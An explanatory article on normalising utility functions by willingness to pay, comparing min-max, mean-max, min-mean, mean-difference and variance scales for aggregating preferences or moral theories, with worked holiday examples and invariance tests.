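# Normalising Utility Functions by Willingness to Pay, and Its Use in Combining Preferences for AI Decisions

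## Why utilities need a common scale, and what it means to pay in utility

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Economists, moral philosophers and AI researchers often want to add utility functions together, either to choose for a group or to choose well when unsure what matters. But each function's unit is arbitrary, and the sum depends on the units. A normalisation is a rule that picks one scale for each utility function so that the functions can be added. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) proposes one way of finding such rules, which is to ask how much utility an agent would pay to turn one outcome into another and make that amount the unit.

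### From gambles to numbers

The numbers in a utility function come from choices under risk. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with a person who prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. The banana is assigned utility 1 and the coconut 0. To find the strawberry's utility, we offer the person a choice between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. We vary *s* until the person is indifferent between the two. If that happens at *s* = 0.6, the strawberry has utility 0.6.

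Utilities found this way can be averaged to give the utility of a gamble. Suppose the same person places apples at 0.2 and faces a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. The person is indifferent between the strawberry and a 60% chance of a banana, and between the apple and a 20% chance of one. Replacing each fruit with its equivalent gamble turns the coin toss into a 40% chance of a banana, so its utility is 0.4, halfway between 0.6 and 0.2. This replacement is valid only if the person's preferences obey a few consistency axioms, including transitivity (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C).

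The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we put the coconut at 7 and the banana at 10 instead, each old utility *u* becomes 3*u* + 7, and the strawberry gets 8.8. The person still prefers a strawberry to an even chance of banana or coconut, by 0.6 to 0.5 on the old scale and by 8.8 to 8.5 on the new one. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes their expected values in the same way, so it doesn't change any choice between gambles. Mathematicians call this property affine invariance. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales are related in the same way. A change of scale preserves the ratios between gaps. On both fruit scales, the step from coconut to strawberry is one and a half times the step from strawberry to banana. But a strawberry is "three times as good" as an apple only on the first scale, so that ratio is not a fact about the person's preferences.

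### What the unit does to a sum

This freedom is harmless when there is only one agent. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob are choosing together between a concert and a museum. Ann's utilities are 3 for the concert and 1 for the museum, and Bob's are 2 and 5. The table adds their utilities using three different scales for Ann and the same scale for Bob.

| Scale for Ann | Concert | Museum | Higher sum |
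|---|---|---|---|
| as given | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | museum, by 1 |
| 100 added | 103 + 2 = 105 | 101 + 5 = 106 | museum, by 1 |
| multiplied by 10 | 30 + 2 = 32 | 10 + 5 = 15 | concert, by 17 |

In all three rows, Ann has the same preferences over every gamble. Adding a constant to her utilities raises both sums equally, so it doesn't change which option wins. Multiplying her utilities does change the winner, because it increases her gap from 2 to 20 while Bob's stays at 3.

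Knowing more about Ann and Bob would not help. Narens and Skyrms imagine Adam and Eve weighing what Adam loses by doing the washing against what Eve gains by being spared it. Even perfect knowledge of each other's preferences would not let them make this trade-off, because there is no further fact about the other's unit to learn. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, draw the same conclusion about preference-based utility in general, but add that people very often do seem able to compare the strength of each other's preferences. When people do this, they rely on something beyond the utility functions.

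### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

One might ask why anyone would add utilities at all, given the trouble. The best-known answer is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Assume that each individual has a utility function of the kind just described, that the group's ranking of gambles (or that of an impartial planner) has one too, and that whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Then, as Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility function is

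*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

a weighted sum of the individual functions plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive it for two people in a few steps, using the slightly stronger assumption that a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better for the group. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the group utility be 1 if both get a banana and 0 if both get a coconut. Let it be *w* if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* if Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. Suppose an apple has utility *a* for Ann and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob.

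If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's evaluation matters, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has group utility *aw*. Similarly, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has group utility *sv*. Suppose there are two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both tosses give each person an even chance of the nicer fruit, so Ann and Bob are indifferent between them, and the group must be too. If *x* is the group utility of apple and strawberry together, the tosses have group utilities *x*/2 and (*aw* + *sv*)/2. These must be equal, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

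The premises imply a weighted sum but don't determine the weights *w* and *v*. With one banana and one coconut to hand out, Ann should get the banana if *w* exceeds *v*, and Bob should get it if *v* exceeds *w*. The premises don't settle which, because either choice benefits one person at the other's expense. The choice of weights is also tied to the choice of units, since multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing Ann's weight by 10 leaves the group ranking unchanged. We can therefore build the weights into the scales and use an unweighted sum, but we then have to decide how to choose the scales.

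Philosophers disagree about how much interpersonal comparison the theorem contains. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from it, given a group ranking that one already judges to be fair. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, rejects both positions and treats the weights as constants that carry units, much as a price per kilogram converts kilograms into money. On all three views, something other than the theorem must determine the particular weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), for instance, need an additional axiom of impartiality to obtain equal weights on utilities that run from 0 to 1, and a normalisation is the same kind of addition to the theorem.

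### One agent with several utility functions

The same arithmetic applies when a single decision-maker is unsure which utility function to follow. The usual example is uncertainty between moral theories. The decision-maker gives each theory a credence, which is the probability that it is right, then multiplies each theory's valuation of an option by that credence and adds the results. Philosophers call choosing the option with the highest total maximising expected choice-worthiness, where an option's choice-worthiness is the net strength of the reasons for choosing it.

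Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) illustrates the problem with the example of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Suppose a decision-maker has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and can fill an empty universe with either one person at utility 100 or a thousand people at utility 10 each. The single person scores 100 on both views, so the expected value is 100. The thousand people score 10 on the average view and 10,000 on the total view, so their expected value is 9.9 + 100 = 109.9, and the decision-maker chooses the option favoured by the view with only 1% credence. Dividing all of total utilitarianism's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks populations, but the expected values become roughly 99 and 10, so the decision-maker chooses the single person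 instead.

Armstrong then adds an "exponential" utilitarianism that multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Ten thousand people with utility 1 each would score 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has more than three thousand digits, so a credence of one in a trillion in that theory is enough for it to determine every decision.

The average and total views can be put on a common scale by assuming that they agree about worlds of a certain population, but the result depends heavily on which population is chosen. MacAskill and colleagues try two. The effect can be seen in a choice they use elsewhere in the article, halving average well-being in order to quadruple the population, applied here to eight billion people whose average well-being is 1. If the views agree about worlds containing one person, the change is a loss of 0.5 on the average view and a gain of eight billion on the total view,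 so the total view prevails unless its credence is below about one in sixteen billion. If they agree instead about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the gain on the total view shrinks to less than 10⁻⁹⁰, and the average view prevails at practically any credence. Neither assumption is obviously wrong. A number of philosophers have concluded that comparisons between theories are never possible, or almost never, and some of them count this as a strong reason to give up maximising expected choice-worthiness.

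Comparing theories is formally analogous to comparing people, as MacAskill and colleagues note, but the two problems differ in two important ways. A single decision-maker can use its credences in the theories as weights and has only the units to settle, while a group has to settle both. The members of a group can also bargain, threaten and walk away, whereas a single decision-maker torn between two theories has no opponent.

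### Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong's suggestion in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* applies to both settings. It uses a game with two possible outcomes, in which each player can pay some of their own utility to switch the outcome. The most a player would pay is that player's stake in the change, and the normalisation divides the player's utility function by this stake. For a change from outcome A to a better outcome B, the stake is *u*(B) − *u*(A). Replacing *u* with 3*u* + 7 triples the stake, so the division cancels the arbitrary multiplier and leaves only an added constant, which cannot affect the decision. The method does not settle which change to use, and Armstrong's main observation was that several existing scales, such as the one that sets the gap between an agent's worst and best options to 1, correspond to different choices of change. Scales that depend on the square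 of the utility, such as variance normalisation, did not seem to Armstrong to fit this pattern.

### How anyone can pay in utility

Readers of the post asked what it means to pay utility. The idea is puzzling because an agent that maximises its expected utility would never give any up on balance. One commenter replied that the payment happens outside the game, meaning that the agent accepts something it dislikes in one part of its life to get a better result in another. The same commenter thought the post was unclear about when it meant an agent's overall utility function and when it meant only the part that concerns the game.

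Moving from the museum to the concert is worth 2 units of utility to Ann. Suppose Ann can secure the concert by working overtime, and each hour of overtime lowers Ann's utility by 0.5. After three hours Ann would still be ahead by 0.5, four hours would leave Ann's overall utility unchanged, and Ann would refuse a fifth. The most Ann would pay is therefore four hours, or 2 units, which is the difference in utility between the two outings. A maximal payment measures a difference in utility, even if no one actually makes the payment.

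The example assumes that an hour of overtime is equally bad for Ann whichever outing follows. If the overtime made her too tired to enjoy the concert, its effects inside and outside the game could no longer be separated, and four hours would not measure the gap. An agent that cared only about the outing would have nothing to pay with, although the gap of 2 would still exist. Moral theories are in that position by nature, so a theory's willingness to pay is the size of the difference between two options on its own scale.

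Payment can also mean two different things, which lead to different scales. In Armstrong's wording, each player pays in their own utility. Bob gains 3 units by moving from the concert to the museum, so Bob's stake in that change is 3 and Ann's is 2. These figures are no more comparable than the utilities they came from. Dividing each player's utility by that player's stake makes both stakes 1 by construction, so if the change that sets the scale is also the one in dispute, Ann and Bob tie.

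Ann and Bob could instead pay in a good that both of them have, such as time. If an hour of overtime lowers Bob's utility by 3 units, he would work one hour for the museum, while Ann would work four for the concert. These figures don't depend on the units of either utility function. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, each hour lowers her utility by 5 and the gap between the concert and the museum is 20, so she would still work four hours. If we scale both functions so that an hour of overtime lowers each person's utility by the same amount, the concert wins by four to one. This assumes that an hour really is the same sacrifice for both, which may not be true if Bob has small children at home and Ann does not. Money raises a familiar version of this doubt. Critics say that differences in wealth make willingness to pay a poor proxy for utility, and Bar-Gill's *Willingness to Pay* develops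 this criticism formally.

### What a normalisation is for

Whether a tie between Ann and Bob is a good answer depends on what the scale is for. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three aims and decline to choose among them.

A normalisation may be intended to describe how the strengths of different people's preferences actually compare. In that case, setting everyone's best and worst outcomes to the same two numbers makes a strong factual claim, that people's best outcomes are equally good for them and their worst equally bad. Suppose Ann is mildly interested in most things and Bob is passionate about all of them. Dividing each person's utilities by their stakes, the gap between their best and worst outcomes, would erase the difference the normalisation was meant to capture, and no choice either of them makes between gambles could reveal the error. Measuring preferences by payment in a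 shared good is more likely to capture the difference, provided that giving up the same amount of the good is equally bad for everyone.

The aim may instead be fairness, with no claim that the chosen scale is the true one. The standard worry is the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that adding up everyone's true utilities would give them whatever they wanted at everyone else's expense. A group may deliberately scale down that person's utilities. Giving everyone equal stakes then expresses something like the principle that nobody should have a bigger say merely for wanting things more.

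The most modest aim of a common scale is to reach a decision. Even if there is no fact about how Ann's preferences compare with Bob's, they still have to decide where to go on Saturday. In range voting, each voter scores the options between a fixed minimum and maximum, and the option with the highest total wins. This is a reasonable way to decide even if nobody believes that one voter's ten equals another's. A scale used only for this purpose can be inconvenient or easy to manipulate, but it can't be false, because it isn't meant to describe how people's preferences actually compare.

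Fairness is harder to invoke when combining moral theories, because a theory cannot be wronged the way a person can when their wishes are ignored. If a decision is minor according to a theory, perhaps it should count as minor in the sum too. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it by appealing to the decision-maker's interests. Without some rescaling, a theory that the decision-maker considers almost certainly wrong can determine nearly every choice merely because its numbers are enormous.

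## Computing the scale from what an agent would pay

To compute a scale from willingness to pay, we first choose a change for each agent to pay for. We name an outcome *b* that agent *i* wants to avoid and an outcome *a* that it prefers. Either may be a gamble, or whatever follows from putting a particular decision-maker in charge. The agent's stake is then a difference in expected utility,

*N*ᵢ = E[*u*ᵢ | *a*] − E[*u*ᵢ | *b*],

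where E[*u*ᵢ | *a*] is the agent's average utility if *a* happens. We then divide the agent's utility function by the stake, multiply by the agent's weight *w*ᵢ, and add up the results for all agents. The group chooses the option *x* with the highest total,

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*)/*N*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*)/*N*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)/*N*ₙ.

For moral theories, the weights are the credences. In a reply to a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong writes the stake in this general form, as the difference in expected utility between two policies. A policy specifies what to do in every situation that may arise.

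The agent has to prefer *a* to *b*. If it preferred *b*, the stake would be negative, and dividing by it would reverse the agent's preferences. Dividing by a positive stake cancels any arbitrary multiplier. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a related reason for normalising, which is that agents could otherwise overshadow the others by reporting extremely high utilities.

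Because we divide by the stake, a larger stake makes each unit of the agent's utility count for less. This is easy to get backwards. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested pricing the move from the policy actually followed to the policy a theory ranks highest, assuming that the theory would lose weight as it did better, but later found a sign error. If the policy followed is already nearly as good by the theory's standards, the move is worth little, so the stake is small and the theory's weight goes up.

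### Four questions and their answers

Suppose Uma and Vic have equal weights and must agree on one of four holidays. Their utility functions *u* and *v* are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma (*u*) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Vic (*v*) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The min-max scale is based on what Uma would pay to take the decision away from an opponent who wants the exact opposite of what she does. Armstrong calls this opponent the agent's nemesis. Uma's nemesis would choose C or D, which are worth 0 to her, and she would choose A, which is worth 10, so her stake is 10. Vic's nemesis would choose A and Vic would choose D, so his stake is also 10. Dividing each person's utilities by their stake puts their worst and best holidays 1 apart.

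If the holiday would otherwise be drawn at random, Uma's expected utility is 3.75 and Vic's is 6. Being able to choose the holiday is therefore worth 10 − 3.75 = 6.25 to Uma and 10 − 6 = 4 to Vic. Dividing each person's utilities by that person's value gives the mean-max scale.

For the min-mean scale, Uma pays to have her nemesis replaced by the random draw, without getting control herself. Her stake is 3.75 − 0 = 3.75 and Vic's is 6 − 0 = 6. The min-max scale covers both this step and the step from the random draw to control, so the mean-max and min-mean stakes always add up to the min-max stake, which here is 10 for both people.

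To compute the mean-difference scale, we draw two holidays at random, with repeats allowed, and ask what Uma would pay to swap the one she likes less for the one she likes more. She would pay the difference between their utilities to her. Her stake is the average difference over all sixteen equally likely draws, which is 70/16 = 4.375. Vic's stake is 64/16 = 4. Ruling out repeats would multiply both stakes by 4/3 and leave the choice unchanged.

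| Scale | What the agent pays for | Uma's stake | Vic's stake | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min-max | nemesis to own control | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| mean-max | chance to own control | 6.25 | 4 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.50 | D |
| min-mean | nemesis to chance | 3.75 | 6 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| mean-difference | worse to better of two random options | 4.375 | 4 | 2.29 | 2.64 | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |

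The totals in different rows are in different units, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

### Why the choice moves

Only the ratio of the two stakes affects the decision. Let *k* be Vic's stake divided by Uma's, so that one of Uma's units is worth *k* of Vic's. In Vic's units, the four totals are 10*k* for A, 5*k* + 6 for B, 8 for C and 10 for D. A has the highest total when *k* is above 1.2, D when it is below 0.8, and B in between. C never has the highest total, because D is just as good for Uma and better for Vic. The value of *k* is 1 on the min-max scale, about 0.91 on mean-difference, 0.64 on mean-max and 1.6 on min-mean.

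The last two differ so much because a random holiday suits Vic better than it suits Uma. Compared with the random draw, Uma has 6.25 to gain and 3.75 to lose, while Vic has 4 to gain and 6 to lose. The mean-max scale sets both possible gains to 1, so Vic loses 1.5 if the group chooses A, while Uma loses only 0.6 if it chooses D. D therefore does better. The min-mean scale sets both possible losses to 1, so Uma gains 1.67 from A, while Vic gains only 0.67 from D, and A does better.

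### Taking control from an opponent

The min-max scale is the oldest of the four in this literature and the most criticised. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000 under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013), an early version of the pricing idea, calls min-max "a very silly one" but grants that it has more good properties than any other weighting. The post also suggests, as a possible research direction, replacing the no-deal outcome with what an "anti-agent" or a randomly selected agent would do. These suggestions are the starting points of the min-max and mean-max questions.

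The best argument for min-max is that a few plausible conditions leave no other choice. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands. They keep most of the list in a strengthened form. The group's preferences must obey the usual axioms for gambles, an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher, swapping people's names must make no difference, and preferences about unavailable options must not matter. But they relax the demand that removing an option should never affect how the rest are ranked. In their version it applies only to a "comparable" option, meaning one that each person finds exactly as good as some gamble over the options that remain. The only rule that satisfies all of these conditions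 is to put everyone on the min-max scale and add. (For two people the theorem assumes at least eight conceivable alternatives, though not all of them need be available.)

The holiday example illustrates the central step. If A and D are the only holidays on offer, Uma and Vic have exactly opposite preferences. An impartial planner then has no reason to prefer either holiday, so A and D must tie. Adding B and C must leave them tied, because both options are comparable. Uma finds B as good as an even chance of A or D, and Vic finds it as good as a 60% chance of D. Uma finds C as good as D, and Vic finds it as good as an 80% chance of D. A's total is 10 divided by Uma's stake and D's is 10 divided by Vic's, so A and D tie only if the stakes are equal, as they are on the min-max scale. With equal stakes, B wins.

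On the mean-max scale, A and D also tie when they are the only options, since both stakes are 5. But once B and C are available, D leads by 2.5 to 1.6. Someone who prefers mean-max must therefore believe that options in the middle can legitimately change how much Uma's wishes count against Vic's. This claim needs defending, but it isn't absurd, since those options do change what Uma and Vic could expect from an option chosen at random.

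The condition does not help when the new option is worse than everything else. For example, suppose a fifth holiday, E, is worth −10 to Uma and 0 to Vic. Nobody would choose it, since A is much better for Uma and no worse for Vic. Yet adding E doubles Uma's min-max stake to 20, which halves her weight and moves the decision from B to D. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Arrow, who had noticed by 1951 that scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 makes the group's ranking sensitive to options that are worse for everybody.

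Armstrong has a similar worry about min-max. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter at all, and suspects that counting it opens a utility function up to extortion. E shows one way this could happen. If Vic can make E available, the mere possibility of it reduces Uma's weight, and he gets his favourite holiday without carrying out any threat. The worry is weaker when a single agent is unsure of its own values. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* (2017) takes up that case because an agent whose only opponent is itself can't be extorted.

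Commenters on the 2018 post raised two further objections, one of which was that min-max lets behaviour depend on extremely remote possibilities. Armstrong replied that the minimum is the expected utility of the worst policy the agent could follow, not the worst thing that could happen. An asteroid strike that no policy could cause or prevent adds nothing to the gap between the best and worst policies. This answers part of the objection, but the worst policy available to a powerful agent may still be one it would never consider.

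The other objection was that min-max gives overwhelming weight to theories under which no outcome is very bad. If a theory's worst case is only slightly worse than its ordinary one, its range is small, and dividing by the range magnifies all the differences in value between outcomes.

MacAskill and colleagues describe an even more awkward case, caused by how a theory spreads its values between the extremes. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family of four. On the min-max scale, lying moves the absolutist theory's value from the top of its range to the bottom. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, saving the family gains the utilitarian theory only 4 out of 20 billion.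 Under min-max, Sophie should therefore tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. MacAskill and colleagues take this as a reason to reject min-max. The only apparent defence is that Sophie's theories should be scaled over a less extreme set of options.

### Taking control from chance

Armstrong has said that mean-max is the most appealing of these scales. The argument is that an agent with one utility function tries to move the world from a random outcome to the one it values most, and the mean-max stake measures the value of fully succeeding. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes equalising the stakes as giving each utility function an equal opportunity to move the outcome away from the random one and towards the one it ranks highest. The argument doesn't need a nemesis, and the worst outcome has no special role.

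In 2017 Armstrong also pointed out that the mean-max stake is what an agent completely ignorant of its own utility function would pay to discover it. Suppose Uma knows that one of the four holidays is worth 10 to her, one is worth 5 and two are worth nothing, but not which is which. Every choice then has an expected utility of 3.75, so she may as well choose at random. Once she learns her preferences, she chooses A and gets 10. The knowledge is therefore worth 6.25 to her, the same amount she would pay to choose for herself instead of leaving the choice to chance. Decision theorists call such a price the expected value of perfect information.

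This reading requires complete ignorance. Suppose instead that an agent knows its true utility function is either *u* or *v*, with equal probability. If it takes the numbers at face value, its best choice is B, with an expected utility of 5.5. If it learned which function was right, it could always get 10, so the information is worth 4.5. But if we write Vic's function in units twice as large, so that it becomes (0, 3, 4, 5), the best uninformed choice is A, with an expected utility of 5. The informed agent now gets 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, so the information is worth only 2.5. To price this information, we would already need a common scale for the two functions, which is what we were trying to find. Complete ignorance avoids this problem because we price each function separately.

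Such a price should be positive, which fits a more general result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's own values has strictly positive expected utility. On the mean-max scale, the corresponding result follows simply because the best option is always better than the average one unless all the options are equally good.

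One objection to mean-max is that bad options still count, because they lower the average. If holiday E were worth −1,000 to Uma, her min-max stake would rise from 10 to 1,010 and her mean-max stake from 6.25 to 207. Mean-max therefore reduces the scope for extortion but does not eliminate it.

Mean-max also treats a theory and its inversion differently. MacAskill and colleagues compare a "top-heavy" theory, on which most options are nearly as good as possible and a few are dreadful, with its inversion, on which most options are poor and a few are superb. The top-heavy theory gets more weight because its mean-max stake is smaller, and they see no reason for this difference. The same asymmetry appears in the holiday example. Uma's nemesis ranks the same holidays in reverse, with gaps of the same size, but Uma's mean-max stake is 6.25 and her nemesis's is 3.75. Min-max and mean-difference assign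 them equal stakes.

Armstrong came to think that the real weakness was the random draw, partly because it includes options that no party would consider sensible. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* replaces the draw with the random dictator policy, which picks a party at random and does what that party likes best.

A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* suggested a compromise between chance and the nemesis. The commenter argued that with ten theories to combine, we can let each one rule out about a tenth of the options as terrible, but we can't let any of them rate one option as enormously good. So we draw about nine options at random and set the worst of them to 0 and the best of all the options to 1. If we average over the draws, drawing one option gives mean-max, and the result approaches min-max as the number drawn grows. For Uma and Vic, the choice remains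 D when we draw up to three options and becomes B when we draw four or more.

### Replacing the opponent, and swapping random options

The min-mean scale has few supporters. In 1970 Amartya Sen mentioned an equivalent rule, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities over all the options sum to 1, to show that min-max was not the only even-handed choice. Uma's and Vic's utilities already start at 0, and they sum to 15 and 24 respectively. Dividing by these sums gives totals of 0.67 for A, 0.58 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.42 for D, which are the min-mean totals divided by four, the number of options. Andrew Sepielli made a similar point in 2013 by asking why one should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than the mean and maximum. Both used these alternatives to argue that min-max is arbitrary, and neither recommended them.

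Armstrong sees no meaning in the min-mean stake, since it measures only the distance between complete disaster and a random policy. One could defend it by arguing that a member of a large group will never control the decision, and can realistically hope only to keep a hostile agent from controlling it. Even so, min-mean has both of the defects already described. It depends directly on the worst outcome, as min-max does, and it reverses the unequal treatment of mirror images by giving more weight to a theory on which most options are poor than to its mirror image, on which most are good.

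The mean-difference scale avoids these troubles fairly well. It uses the gaps between all the options, so one extreme option affects it less than it affects min-max, and it gives an agent and its nemesis the same stake. It also handles Sophie's case better. Suppose half of her options involve an absolute wrong, and that two randomly drawn options differ by ten lives on average according to her utilitarian theory. The absolutist stake is then half of that theory's range, and the utilitarian stake is ten lives. A lie that saves four people gains 0.99 × 4/10, or about 0.4, and loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so she should lie. MacAskill and colleagues, who added this scale to the literature, judge it superior to min-max, mean-max and min-mean on such cases, although they prefer variance normalisation overall.

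This scale's price question is harder to justify. A party might bargain for control of a decision, but nobody will offer Uma the better of two randomly drawn holidays. The stake measures how spread out her preferences are, and the story about payment adds little. Like the two scales that use an average option, this one also depends on the probability we assign to each option in the random draw.

### One change for everybody

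On all four scales, the change being priced is described the same way for everyone but means different things for different people. "Taking control", for example, gives Uma A and Vic D. We could instead ask everyone to price exactly the same change. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) study this for gambles over sums of money, where everyone prefers more to less. They pick one shift of probability that everyone likes and divide each person's expected utility by the expected utility that person gains from the shift. If the shift moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest, which are everyone's worst and best prizes, the result is the min-max scale.

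Any other shift that everybody likes is equally legitimate, and it generally gives different weights. Caradonna and Raines think this is why Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. To see how much the weights can vary in the holiday example, suppose Uma and Vic face a lottery between A and D, and we ask each what they would pay to replace it with B for certain.

| Chance of A | Chance of D | Uma's gain from B | Vic's gain from B | Choice on the resulting scale |
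|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 58% | 0.8 | 0.2 | D |
| 45% | 55% | 0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| 48% | 52% | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |

Both people welcome the change in every row, and a difference of three percentage points in the lottery is enough to decide who gets their favourite holiday. Pricing the same change for both people therefore doesn't make the scale neutral. There must be a further reason for choosing that change, such as that it involves a good worth the same to everyone.

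### An agent with nothing at stake

An agent that finds all the options equally good would pay nothing for any of these changes, so its stake is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Conventions for this case vary. Lockhart counts every option as maximally right according to such a theory and gives each the top score. Peitler and Schlag give every option 0, MacAskill and colleagues leave the original function unchanged, and Armstrong excludes constant functions from the start. The choice of convention doesn't affect how the options rank, because each one adds the same amount to every option's total or adds nothing.

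Near-indifference is more troublesome. Suppose Wen joins the trip. She would give up one minute's sleep to get C and is otherwise indifferent between the options, though she cares a great deal about other things in her life. On the min-max scale her function becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and C wins with a total of 1.8, even though D is as good for Uma and better for Vic. If Wen became completely indifferent, B would win again. Her preference has its full effect however weak it is, unless it is exactly zero. Only a scale that includes the other things she cares about could reflect how slight her interest in the holiday is.

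With other questions, a stake can be zero even though the agent is far from indifferent. Uma would pay nothing to replace C with D, because both are worth 0 to her, but she cares very much about getting A. The same can happen with the random dictator policy. If every other party's favourite option is also among the best for one party, that party gains nothing by taking control, and its normalised utilities become infinite. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong accepts the infinite weight, satisfying that party completely and letting the others decide among the options it considers best. The others lose less than one might expect, because all their favourites are among those options.

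## Choosing the options, probabilities and moment for measuring the stake

The stakes computed for Uma and Vic depend on the list of holidays as well as on their preferences. Uma values holidays A, B, C and D at 10, 5, 0 and 0, and Vic values them at 0, 6, 8 and 10. Suppose the brochure lists holiday A twice, under different names. Nobody gains a new choice, but a random draw now picks Uma's favourite two times in five instead of one in four. Her average rises from 3.75 to 5 and Vic's falls from 6 to 4.8, which changes the decision on two of the scales.

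| Times A is listed | Uma's mean-max stake | Vic's mean-max stake | Mean-max choice | Min-mean choice | Min-max choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 6.25 | 4 | D | A | B |
| twice | 5 | 5.2 | B | B | B |
| three times | 4.17 | 6 | A | D | B |

On the mean-max scale, whoever writes the brochure can give Uma her favourite, A, by listing it three times. On the min-mean scale, listing A three times gives Vic his favourite instead. The min-max choice is B however many times A is listed, because a copy can't change anyone's best or worst option.

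The two names should share the probability that A had before, an eighth each, so that both averages stay the same. But then someone has to assign the probabilities, because counting options won't give the right ones. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives examples where the right assignment is unclear. If an agent selects an option by typing its name, a random typist hits a short name more often than a long one, and nearly always types nonsense and so does nothing. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether a random policy should treat them as two equal options or as twenty-one.

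### Four tests

Armstrong compared the scales by asking which changes to the option set do not change them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* defines the tests. A scale passes the reflection test if an agent and its nemesis have the same stake. It passes the clone test if deleting one of two options that every party rates equally does not change the scale.

The other two tests concern information that nobody cares about. Suppose Uma and Vic will learn, before choosing a holiday, whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. A policy can now specify one holiday for red and another for blue, so there are sixteen policies instead of four. Weak irrelevance requires that ruling out one of the two colours does not affect the decision. Strong irrelevance requires the same when the agent might also observe some third thing, which may matter a great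 deal.

| Scale | Reflection | Clones | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min-max | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| mean-max | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| min-mean | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| mean-difference | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| variance | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The first three scales pass both irrelevance tests because the values of the best, worst and average policies are averages over the colours. Uma's best policy is A for both red and blue, which is still worth 10 to her.

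A random policy picks its red and blue holidays independently, so a good pick for one colour often offsets a bad pick for the other. If the colours are equally likely, this halves the variance for both Uma and Vic. Their relative scale stays the same, so variance passes the weak test. The mean-difference stakes also shrink, from 4.375 to 3.24 for Uma and from 4 to 2.97 for Vic, but not in quite the same proportion. The ratio of Vic's stake to Uma's rises from 0.914 to 0.916, so the mean difference fails the test, although in this example the change would matter only in an extremely close decision.

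*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the 2018 post, states without qualification that variance fails to combine indistinguishable choices. This is consistent with variance satisfying weak irrelevance, because the 2018 test uses the strong version, with three possible worlds of which only two are indistinguishable.

The strong version can go badly wrong by letting irrelevant details change how much a utility function counts. Suppose an agent has an even chance of facing a decision about forests and an even chance of facing one about roads. One of its utility functions depends only on the forests and the other only on the roads. Each has variance 1 within its own decision, and so variance ¼ over complete policies. Now suppose the forest decision could arrive under any of a hundred equally likely shades of starlight. Each shade has probability 1/200, so the variance of the forest function drops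 to 100 × (1/200)², or 1/400. Its standard deviation falls from ½ to 1/20, and the normalisation multiplies the function by ten to compensate. In any small matter where the two functions conflict, forests now count ten times as much as before, only because the starlight can vary.

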